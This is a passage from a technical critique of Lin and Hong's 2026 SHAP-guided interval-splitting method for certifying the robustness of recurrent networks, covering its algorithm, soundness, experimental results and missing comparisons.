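The pseudocode keeps a set fraction of the cross-zero neurons, with a minimum of one. In the experiments, Lin and Hong kept five and allowed at most 31 splits. That is exactly enough to split all five neurons on every path (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31), which produces 32 branches.

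Lin and Hong's worked example has two cross-zero neurons. Neuron 2 has the interval [−0.04, 0.09] at timestep 1, and neuron 4 has the interval [−0.02, 0.05] at timestep 2. The method splits neuron 2 first because its timestep is earlier, which gives one branch with [−0.04, 0] and another with [0, 0.09]. Lin and Hong assumed the output bounds rather than computing them from a network, so the example shows the order of the steps but is not evidence that the split helps.

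To see what the recomputation could do, suppose also that the neurons are ReLUs bounded by parallel lines, that neuron 4 receives neuron 2's activation with weight −0.5, and that the rest of neuron 4's input depends only on the second frame. The given intervals then imply that the rest of the input lies between 0.025 and 0.036. On the negative branch, neuron 2 outputs 0, so neuron 4's interval shrinks to that range. It no longer crosses zero, so one split has removed the relaxation error of both neurons. On the positive branch, neuron 4 still crosses zero, so the search may have to split it too.

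### Scoring neurons by attribution

SHAP is a method for explaining a model's output on one input. It takes the difference between that output and the average output on a set of background inputs, and divides it among the input's features. In its exact form, a feature's share is the change in the output when the feature's real value replaces its background value, averaged over all possible orders of replacing the features.

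There are far too many orders to try them all, so Lin and Hong use an approximation based on gradients. The features are the entries of the hidden state $a^{(t)}$, and the background consists of random sequences from the permitted region. Following the description of this approximation in the documentation of Captum, a library of attribution methods, the score of neuron $r$ at timestep $t$ is roughly the size of

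$$\phi_r^{(t)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial a_r^{(t)}}\,\left(a_r^{(t)} - \tilde a_r^{(t)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde a_r^{(t)}$ is the neuron's activation on a background sequence, and the gradient is taken at a random point between the two hidden states. According to Captum's documentation, the approximation assumes independent features, but hidden neurons that all receive the same frames are not independent.

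The gradient is much like the backward coefficient in the linear bounds, since both measure how strongly the neuron influences the score. The other factor in the attribution is how far the activation moves on random samples, whereas a neuron loosens the bound in proportion to the gap of its envelope, which depends on the worst cases at the two ends of the interval. In a high-dimensional space, random samples come nowhere near those worst cases.

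An eighth of a CIFAR-10 image contains 384 numbers. If a worst-case $\ell_2$ perturbation can shift a pre-activation at timestep 1 by 1 in either direction, a sequence drawn uniformly from the permitted region typically shifts it by only about 0.05. Consider two ReLU neurons with equal influence on the score. The first has the interval from −1 to 1, so its clean pre-activation is 0 and random samples switch it on and off. The second has the interval from −1.3 to 0.7, so its clean pre-activation is −0.3. Practically no random sample switches it on, so its attribution is zero, yet its gap is 0.455, only slightly below the first neuron's 0.5.

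The activations of neurons that stay on rise on some samples and fall on others, and these changes cancel on average if the network is nearly linear around the clean input. According to the SHAP documentation, the attributions converge to values that add up to the difference between the expected output and the output on the input being explained. This difference is small when the background samples closely surround that input, and with few samples much of the ranking may be noise. Lin and Hong acknowledge that other background samples or random seeds can change the ranking, especially among neurons with similar scores.

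With enough samples, though, the attributions that remain after averaging should belong mostly to neurons that switch on and off across the samples. Their clean pre-activations are close to zero, so their intervals at timestep 1 are nearly centred on zero, where the gap is largest for a given width. The ranking may therefore work better than its definition suggests, but it can still miss neurons that only a worst-case perturbation would switch.

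The score also leaves out the rival classes, although the margin depends on their upper bounds. A neuron that feeds only a rival's score gets no attribution, even if its relaxation error makes the proof fail. Computing the attributions for the difference between the two scores would correct this without changing the rest of the method.

Most other rules for choosing a neuron estimate the effect of the split itself. BaBSR estimates the change in the bound, and filtered smart branching tries the splits that BaBSR rates highest. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes filtered smart branching as a special case of lookahead that looks one level ahead in the search. Marabou, the verifier inside RnnVerify, uses a rule called pseudo-impact, which estimates how much a ReLU affects the total violation of the constraints.

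An older rule for feed-forward ReLU networks suits recurrent networks better than attribution does. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) scores a split by its indirect effect on the envelopes of the neurons that follow. In an unrolled network, those include all the neurons at later timesteps, where Lin and Hong expect the benefit. Attribution doesn't measure this effect because it follows a neuron's influence through the real network, which has no envelopes.

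Li, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an effective and interpretable refinement approach for DNN verification*, also wanted to base refinement on an explanation, but of the failed proof instead of the prediction. Their tool, Surgeon, treats the failure as a bug, looks for its root cause and generates a fix. Explaining the failure seems more natural for choosing splits, because a neuron can matter a lot to the prediction but cause hardly any relaxation error.

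### Why the earliest neuron goes first

An early split can narrow the intervals and tighten the envelopes at every later timestep, whereas a split at the last timestep affects only the output bounds. Splitting earlier timesteps first can also let the search skip later candidates, because their recomputed intervals may no longer cross zero, as in the example with neuron 4.

However, the recomputation takes a lot of compute. Computing the intervals at timestep $k$ requires a backward pass through the $k-1$ earlier timesteps, so a 32-frame sequence needs $1 + 2 + \dots + 31 = 496$ backward steps. After a split at timestep 1, the verifier repeats all 496 steps on each branch. After a split at timestep 16 it repeats 376, and after one at timestep 31 it repeats 31. A full tree of 31 splits has 62 branches to recompute, so in the worst case it takes about 62 times as much work as computing the original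 intervals. β-CROWN and GenBaB avoid this recomputation by keeping the old intervals.

Sorting by timestep also discards some of the information in the ranking. Suppose splitting one neuron would complete the proof, and that neuron has the latest timestep of the five. The search splits the other four first, which takes 15 splits if none of them helps, and then splits the decisive neuron on each of the 16 resulting branches. Splitting in order of attribution might have completed the proof after one split. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, warn that a poor order can produce exponentially many sub-problems. They train their own rule by reinforcement learning on earlier queries about the same network.

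Splitting early neurons first makes sense only in networks whose recurrence amplifies errors. If the recurrence shrinks errors, splitting a late neuron is better. The attribution should partly reflect this, since its gradient passes through the same recurrent matrix, but the sorting does not take it into account. Lin and Hong mention, as future work, policies that predict the gain in margin before each split.

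### Two rules for the split point

In vanilla networks, the method always splits at zero for both ReLU and tanh, although zero can be a poor choice for tanh when the interval is lopsided.

For LSTMs, Lin and Hong split the pre-activation interval of a sigmoid or tanh gate at the point $p^*$ that minimises the total area of the two new envelopes, which is also GenBaB's objective. They describe this rule as requiring more computation but being tighter. For ReLU, the rule again places the split at zero.

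The method applies the area rule only after choosing a neuron, and it still chooses only from cross-zero neurons. For smooth functions, this filter excludes some of the neurons with the largest relaxation errors. A tanh envelope over the interval from 0.1 to 3 has an area of about 1.06, even with the best lines, compared with about 0.02 over the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The method can choose a neuron with the second interval but never one with the first, however high its attribution.

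Splitting an interval at a point other than zero also leaves one branch that still crosses zero. For tanh over the interval from −1 to 3, the best split point is near 1.05, so the left branch runs from −1 to 1.05. Lin and Hong's text rules out splitting the same neuron twice on a path, but the pseudocode would allow it because it checks only whether the interval crosses zero.

Gated cells raise two further difficulties. First, the selection procedure computes one attribution for each entry of the hidden state, but in an LSTM each entry depends on four gate pre-activations per timestep, and the attribution doesn't distinguish between them. Second, POPQORN encloses the products of gates between planes, and the volume between those planes is the error that enters the bound. The split point that minimises the area for one gate's curve may not minimise that volume.

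### Can a split loosen the bound?

Lin and Hong state that the area rule "never loosens the abstraction". They argue that placing the split point at either end of the interval amounts to not splitting, because one branch then has zero width and contributes no area. The rule minimises the total area over all points, including the two ends, so the area after the split can't exceed the area before it.

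This is correct for the envelope of one neuron, but a certificate depends on the margin. In POPQORN, Ko and colleagues compute each bound by maximising or minimising a linear function over all permitted sequences. On each branch, Lin and Hong's split procedure, as printed, sets one end of the neuron's interval to zero and repeats this propagation, but it does not restrict the sequences to those that belong to the branch. The resulting bound can so be worse than before the split, as with the feed-forward lead $\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.3$, whose bound fell from −0.2 to −0.7 on the positive branch.

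In a recurrent network, the damage can also spread through the recomputed intervals. The earlier example network has one hidden ReLU neuron, input weight 1 and recurrent weight −1, and its frames $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ lie within 1 of their clean values 0 and 0.25. Suppose its output $a^{(2)}$ is the score of a rival class, and the predicted class has a constant score of 1.5. The rival's score never exceeds 1.25, so the predicted class always leads by at least 0.25 and the network is robust. The next table shows what happens when the verifier splits the neuron at timestep 1.

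| Case | Interval at timestep 2 | Upper bound on the rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1.75 to 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Negative branch | −0.75 to 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Positive branch, all permitted sequences | −1.75 to 2.25 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Positive branch, only $x^{(1)} \ge 0$ | −1.75 to 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

On the positive branch, the activation $a^{(1)}$ equals $x^{(1)}$, so the pre-activation at timestep 2 is $-x^{(1)} + x^{(2)}$. If $x^{(1)}$ is still allowed to be −1, this reaches 2.25, although no sequence in the branch produces more than 1.25. After the verifier also splits the neuron at timestep 2, the branch where both pre-activations are positive has no relaxation error left, but its bound is still 2.25. As printed, the method therefore cannot certify this robust network at any splitting depth.

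The sign rule of the backward pass predicts when this can happen. For a cross-zero ReLU neuron at timestep 1 with parallel lines, the upper line lies on or above both $v$ and 0 throughout the interval from $l$ to $u$. If the bound uses the upper line and all other intervals stay fixed, replacing that line with $v$ on the positive branch or with 0 on the negative branch can only tighten the bound, even for sequences outside the branch.

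The lower line, $\lambda v$ with $\lambda = u/(u-l)$, gives no such protection, because it lies above $v$ when $v$ is negative and above 0 when $v$ is positive. A bound that uses the lower line can therefore get worse on either branch because of sequences that belong to the other. In the table, the upper bound at timestep 2 uses the lower line at timestep 1 because the recurrent weight is negative.

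The rule explains how the method can succeed without enforcing the branch condition. Many of the neurons that loosen a margin do so through their upper lines, and the condition matters less for them. The rule also shows a weakness of the recomputation. The two ends of a pre-activation interval at timestep 2 use opposite lines of the split neuron, so one end does not move outwards but the other may. In the example with neurons 2 and 4, the positive branch leaves neuron 4's lower end at −0.02 but moves its upper end from 0.05 to 0.056.

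A verifier can limit the damage with almost no extra computation by keeping the tighter of the old and new values, since the old intervals and the old margin remain valid on both branches. In the table, keeping the old interval at timestep 2 improves the positive branch's margin from −0.75 to −0.5, and keeping the old margin gives −0.25. The claim would then hold for margins too, but the branch would still have no certificate. Certifying it requires a bound that uses the condition $x^{(1)} \ge 0$, for example through the Lagrange multipliers of β-CROWN, as Shi and colleagues do in GenBaB.

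Even if the branch condition were enforced, the area of an envelope would still not reliably predict the margin for smooth functions. In an example with two sigmoid neurons, Zhang and colleagues got a better bound from envelopes with six times the area. They distinguish lines that are tightest for one neuron from lines that are tightest for the whole network. Finding the latter is a non-convex optimisation problem, as *DualApp* (2022) notes, so it takes a lot of computation.

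*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) proves, however, that the tightest bounds for single neurons stay tightest through one layer. Zhang and colleagues found bounding lines that are tightest for a whole network if all its weights are non-negative. Neither exception covers a trained recurrent classifier, because it usually has weights of both signs and many timesteps.

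Lin and Hong also say that the search falls back to the ends of the interval when a split brings no gain. Gain here means a reduction in area, and with the best lines, any cut through a tanh or sigmoid curve reduces the area. The rule will therefore almost always split, even when splitting makes the margin worse.

### Certified branches and failed searches

After a split, one branch often has a positive margin and the other does not. According to Lin and Hong's text, the method then refines only the branch that failed. Their pseudocode instead calls the procedure again on both branches and requires both calls to succeed.

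The printed pseudocode never produces a false certificate, but it needlessly splits the certified branch again and tests the two new branches from scratch. If one of them has a looser bound, the original branch may fail although the verifier had already certified it. The certified branch may also have no candidate left that crosses zero, a case the pseudocode doesn't cover. In the version described in the text, a search in which one branch succeeds at every level needs only five splits and ends in six branches.

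Both versions are sound, because the branches together cover every permitted sequence, and minimising over sequences outside a branch can only lower its margin.

Neither version is complete, and more computing time alone would not change that, because the search considers only the neurons on its list and stops at its depth limit. Many cross-zero neurons therefore usually stay relaxed. Even a longer list and a deeper search would not settle every case. Some error always remains for smooth functions, and for ReLU, Wang and colleagues pointed out that bounds computed without the branch conditions can fail even after the verifier has split every neuron.

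The method also doesn't search for counterexamples. The recursive procedure returns only true or false, where false means that it found no proof within its budget. An input with an easily found counterexample therefore uses up the whole search budget and gets the same answer as a robust input whose bounds were slightly too loose. Branch-and-bound methods usually include a counterexample check, which would take very little computation here and could end such a search early.

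## What the 2026 experiments show

Lin and Hong tested their method on 80 small networks, of which 64 are vanilla recurrent networks and 16 are LSTMs. For each network, they took the first 50 test inputs, ran POPQORN without splits until it failed, and then checked whether splitting could complete the proof.

### The networks and the sweep

The vanilla networks have 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden neurons, with either ReLU or tanh. Half classify CIFAR-10 images cut into 8, 12, 24 or 32 frames, and the other half classify handwritten MNIST digits given as sequences of 30, 35, 40 or 45 pen movements. The LSTMs have 4 to 32 hidden units and classify MNIST images cut into 1, 2, 4 or 7 frames.

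An adversary may move every frame by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance. For each input, $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.005 and rises in steps of 0.001, up to 0.1. The search begins at the first radius where POPQORN fails to certify the input, with five candidate neurons and at most 31 splits. If the search certifies the input at that radius, Lin and Hong count the input as recovered. If POPQORN certifies the input at every radius up to 0.1, the search does not run.

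In the paper's text, the verifier certifies the predicted class, but the pseudocode takes the true label as input. The program probably uses the predicted class. If it used the true label, no misclassified input could get a certificate, and the counts would understate the method. But splitting recovered 35 of 50 CIFAR-10 inputs on a network with 16 tanh neurons. If the program used the true label, that network would have to classify at least 70 per cent of the inputs correctly, which is more than one would expect from a recurrent network of that size.

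### What a recovery proves

A recovery raises the certified radius by at least one step of the sweep. The experiments do not measure how far the radius could rise, because Lin and Hong test the split method only at the radius where POPQORN first failed.

Suppose POPQORN can certify an input up to a radius of 0.0398, so in the sweep it succeeds at 0.039 and fails at 0.040. The input counts as recovered whether splitting raises the limit to 0.0401, an increase of less than 1 per cent, or doubles it, and the tables look the same in both cases. Continuing the sweep with splits until the search also failed would have measured the difference.

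The counts also differ from the success rates in most other papers, which measure how many inputs a verifier can certify at one fixed radius. At a fixed radius, a verifier may miss some inputs narrowly and others by a wide margin. Lin and Hong choose the radius separately for each input, so POPQORN usually fails with a margin only slightly below zero. Splitting works best in such cases. "24 of 43 recovered" therefore doesn't mean that splitting would certify 24 more inputs at any one radius.

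Inputs that fail at the first radius, 0.005, are an exception. POPQORN's limit for them could lie anywhere below that value, so the shortfall may be large. The tables don't separate these inputs from the rest.

### CIFAR-10 and pen strokes

The next table gives the recoveries for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. The second number in each cell is how many of the 50 inputs POPQORN failed to certify at some point in the sweep.

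| Frames | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Across all four network widths, splitting recovered 60 per cent of the failed inputs with 8 frames, 43 per cent with 12, 28 per cent with 24 and 26 per cent with 32. Width had a less regular effect. The best results with 8 or 12 frames were at 32 or 64 neurons, while with 32 frames the number of recovered inputs fell from 18 to 4 as the network widened.

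The tanh networks show a similar decline. With 16 neurons, splitting recovered 35, 34, 21 and 16 of 50 inputs as the number of frames rose from 8 to 32. With 64 neurons it recovered 30, 15, 11 and 4.

The pen-stroke sequences are longer, and there are fewer recoveries. POPQORN failed on all 50 inputs for every network here. Each table cell gives the ReLU count followed by the tanh count.

| Pen movements | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
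|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 / 30 | 24 / 19 | 10 / 9 | 4 / 3 |
| 35 | 15 / 21 | 17 / 11 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| 40 | 13 / 22 | 17 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 3 / 0 |
| 45 | 5 / 16 | 11 / 9 | 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 |

On the two tanh networks with 128 neurons and 35 or 40 movements, splitting recovered no inputs. The tanh total rises again from 26 of 200 inputs with 40 movements to 32 with 45. Lin and Hong trained one network per setting, so a jump from 2 recoveries to 9 when the sequence gets longer probably has more to do with the two trained networks than with length.

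With only 50 inputs, small differences mean little. If splitting recovers 25 of 50, the rate for the whole test set could plausibly be anything from about 37 to 63 per cent. The choice of images could explain a difference between 33 and 32, but not the fall from 33 to 17 on the ReLU networks with 32 neurons.

More surprisingly, tanh did better than ReLU on narrow networks, even though a split at zero makes ReLU exact and only tightens a tanh envelope. With 16 neurons, tanh had the higher recovery rate at seven of the eight sequence lengths. Lin and Hong argue that in a narrow network, tightening a few influential envelopes is enough to move the margin, while in a wide one the exactness of ReLU matters more. The way they count recoveries may also contribute, because when POPQORN has only just failed, a partial improvement can count as much as a complete one.

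### Why longer sequences are harder

Lin and Hong attribute the decline with length to their fixed budget. A longer sequence accumulates more relaxation error, so the same few splits remove a smaller share of it. This is plausible because the candidate list covers very little of a large network, even though not every pair of neuron and timestep crosses zero. The smallest CIFAR-10 networks have 8 × 16 = 128 pairs, and five candidates are 4 per cent of them. The largest stroke networks have 45 × 128 = 5,760 pairs, and five candidates are less than 0.1 per cent.

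Splitting recovered fewer inputs on long, narrow networks than on short, wide ones with the same number of pairs. At 512 pairs, it recovered 32 inputs on the ReLU network with 8 frames and 64 neurons, and 18 on the one with 32 frames and 16 neurons. The corresponding counts for tanh were 30 and 16. At 1,024 pairs, the counts were 25 for the short ReLU network and 17 for the long one, and 25 and 10 for tanh. Length therefore has an effect apart from the number of pairs, as one would expect if errors compound through the recurrence.

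Another candidate explanation, besides compounding, is that the total perturbation allowed at a fixed $\varepsilon$ grows with the square root of the number of frames, so it doubles between 8 frames and 32. This shrinks the radius at which any verifier fails. Lin and Hong test each input at its own failing radius, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ partly offsets the extra perturbation. But the step stays at 0.001, which is a larger fraction of a smaller radius. On Ko and colleagues' MNIST networks with 32 neurons, for example, one step is 0.5 per cent of the average certified radius with 4 frames and 2 per cent with 14. A recovery therefore tends to require a larger relative improvement on a long sequence than on a short one, even if splitting works equally well on both.

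For pen strokes, the square-root effect is too small to explain much of the fall in recoveries. Going from 30 movements to 45 raises the total allowance by only 22 per cent, while recoveries across all eight networks fell from 119 to 57 out of 400.

The propagation could also contribute, because looseness from unenforced branch conditions can spread over more timesteps in a longer sequence. Separating these causes would require one experiment that varies the split budget at a fixed length and another that enforces the branch conditions. Lin and Hong ran neither, although they say more candidates and deeper searches might recover more certificates.

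### LSTMs

The next table gives the recoveries for the LSTMs, where Lin and Hong used the area rule instead of splitting at zero.

| Frames | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

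The largest count is 38 of 49, for 2 frames and 8 units. With 7 frames, splitting recovered between 8 and 15 of 50. Lin and Hong describe the count as rising and then falling as the number of frames or units increases, with a peak at 2 frames and around 8 units. They suggest that wider LSTMs benefit less because each split removes a smaller share of the error.

Much of this pattern comes from counting recoveries instead of dividing them by the number of failures. On the LSTM with 1 frame and 32 units, POPQORN certified 34 of the 50 inputs up to 0.1. Splitting recovered 14 of the remaining 16, or 88 per cent, the highest rate in any of the tables. For a single frame, the recovery rate rises steadily with width, from 25 to 88 per cent. For the two wider LSTMs, it falls with each increase in the number of frames, so there is no peak at 2 frames. For the 4-unit network, it rises from 25 to 38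 to 48 per cent, then drops to 22.

The one-frame results have little to do with recurrence because there are no later timesteps whose intervals a split could narrow. All 70 recoveries come from better bounds within the single step. Recurrence plays a part from 2 frames onwards, and by 7 frames the overall rate has fallen to 21 per cent. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the gate relaxations that each timestep adds.

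A sequence of 7 frames is still short compared with the up to 45 that the vanilla networks process. These LSTMs are also no larger than those Ko and colleagues certified in 2019.

### Running time

Splitting made verification slower in every comparison, and Lin and Hong state that the method offers tighter certificates, not a speedup. The slowdown was consistently larger for tanh than for ReLU, because the verifier has to fit new lines to the tanh curve on each branch, while a split ReLU needs no envelope. Verification takes longer on longer sequences with or without splitting, and splitting adds to this effect.

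These ratios are easy to misread because Lin and Hong average the time over the whole sweep. If POPQORN first fails at 0.040, the sweep has already run it 36 times. If the timing includes all those runs, as the description suggests, a ratio of 2 would mean that a single search took as long as 36 ordinary verifications, well below the worst case of 62 recomputed branches.

Computing the SHAP scores adds time that grows steadily with sequence length, since the gradients have to pass back through every timestep. The added time is nearly the same for ReLU and tanh. The program computes the scores once per input and reuses them throughout the search, and Lin and Hong conclude that checking the branches takes most of the time.

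### Comparisons that are missing

This result doesn't support their inference that SHAP is useful because it directs the time-consuming splits to the neurons most likely to change the margin. The experiment measures how long the scoring takes, not how good the resulting choices are. To show that SHAP helps, they would have to run the same search with five random cross-zero neurons, and with a simple rule such as the envelope gap multiplied by the backward coefficient. For ReLU, the verifier already has both numbers from the unsplit pass, so the rule would need almost no extra time. If it recovered as many inputs, computing attributions would be unnecessary. No experiment compares splitting earliest-first with splitting highest-score-first, either.

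POPQORN is the only other verifier in the tables, and it dates from 2019. Lin and Hong cite Prover and GenBaB and argue that neither concentrates on the timesteps that matter most, but they did not run them. GenBaB would have been the natural comparison, since it also splits intervals and its developers had already tested it on an MNIST LSTM of the same size as Lin and Hong's largest. The tables also omit DeepPrism, the verifier that Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, three months before Lin and Hong's paper.

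A modest change to the unsplit method might have recovered many of the same inputs. At a failing radius of 0.05, one step is only 2 per cent of the radius. Better envelopes have gained far more than that without splitting, in CROWN's comparison with Fast-Lin and in Cert-RNN's comparison with POPQORN on vanilla networks. Those results come from other networks and other kinds of perturbation, so they don't prove that better envelopes would outperform splitting here, but they do show that beating POPQORN by one step is an easy test to pass.

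Lin and Hong also report no attacks, which would have put an upper limit on how many inputs could be certified. Without them, nobody knows how many of the inputs that splitting failed to certify are robust at the tested radius. On the ReLU network with 32 frames and 128 neurons, splitting left 46 of 50 inputs without a certificate. If attacks broke 40 of those, the method would have done well, but if they broke none, it would have missed almost everything. The second case looks closer to the truth, because attacks on Ko and colleagues' vanilla networks needed radii many times larger than POPQORN could certify. The likely exceptions are inputs very near a decision boundary, and a quick attack at each radius where certification failed would have found many of them.

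### The limits that Lin and Hong state

Lin and Hong acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They say that the first 50 inputs may not represent the test set, and that larger random samples with confidence intervals would measure the recovery rates better. They would also like the experiments repeated on several trained copies of each network, because random initialization affects the recurrent weights, the intervals and the SHAP rankings.

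Their evaluation leaves out longer sequences, larger hidden states and tasks in which the answer depends strongly on distant parts of the sequence. It covers only perturbations whose Euclidean size is limited separately for each frame. Noise correlated over time, as from a drifting sensor, could give different results. So could another protocol, such as splitting at every radius or giving each input a fixed amount of time. They say that running branches in parallel or caching results would change the absolute running times, but they expect the trade-off between time and tightness to remain.

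One proposal for future work is to train networks to have fewer influential cross-zero neurons, which would also help the unsplit method. Another is to extend the splitting method to GRUs and to classifiers that process a continuous stream of data.

### No recurrent networks in the shared contest

A common set of test problems would settle many of the open comparisons. Feed-forward verification already has one, from the annual contest that Ladner and colleagues describe. The 2026 round had 3,618 problems in 30 benchmark sets. The organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost, set a time limit for each problem, and checked each counterexample by running it through the network.

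The overview of the scored benchmarks lists no recurrent networks. Some of the benchmarks involve sequences but use other kinds of network. In one from Collins Aerospace, convolutional networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time. In another, sentence classifiers with one hidden layer receive each sentence as a single vector from a language model.

Four sets in the contest's extended track are missing from this overview and have no published description yet. Two appear from their names to use variants of the feed-forward collision-avoidance networks. A third concerns adaptive cruise control. The fourth is called "smart turn multimodal", which is also the name of a public model that predicts from sound and video whether a speaker has finished. That model's documentation, *Smart Turn Multimodal*, lists a transformer-based audio encoder and a convolutional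 video network but no recurrent layer, although the contest may have used a different version.

The gap doesn't seem to come from a lack of tools, since α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which came first, third and fifth in the main track, all support recurrent networks, according to their developers. Entrants vote on which benchmarks to score, and every proposed set received at least one vote, so the voting excluded none. It therefore seems that nobody submitted a recurrent benchmark, unless there is one among the undescribed sets.

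Lin and Hong's networks, data and scripts are public and could fill this gap. The contest requires networks in the standard ONNX format, which can represent an unrolled recurrent network because it is an ordinary feed-forward graph. The perturbation limits are harder to express, because the contest's robustness problems usually allow each input number to vary within its own range, while a Euclidean limit on a frame is a quadratic constraint. The version of the contest's specification language introduced in 2026 allows nonlinear operations and should be able to express this constraint. Switching to $\ell_\infty$ limits would avoid the problem and make the results easier to compare with the published LSTM tests of Prover, DeepPrism and GenBaB.
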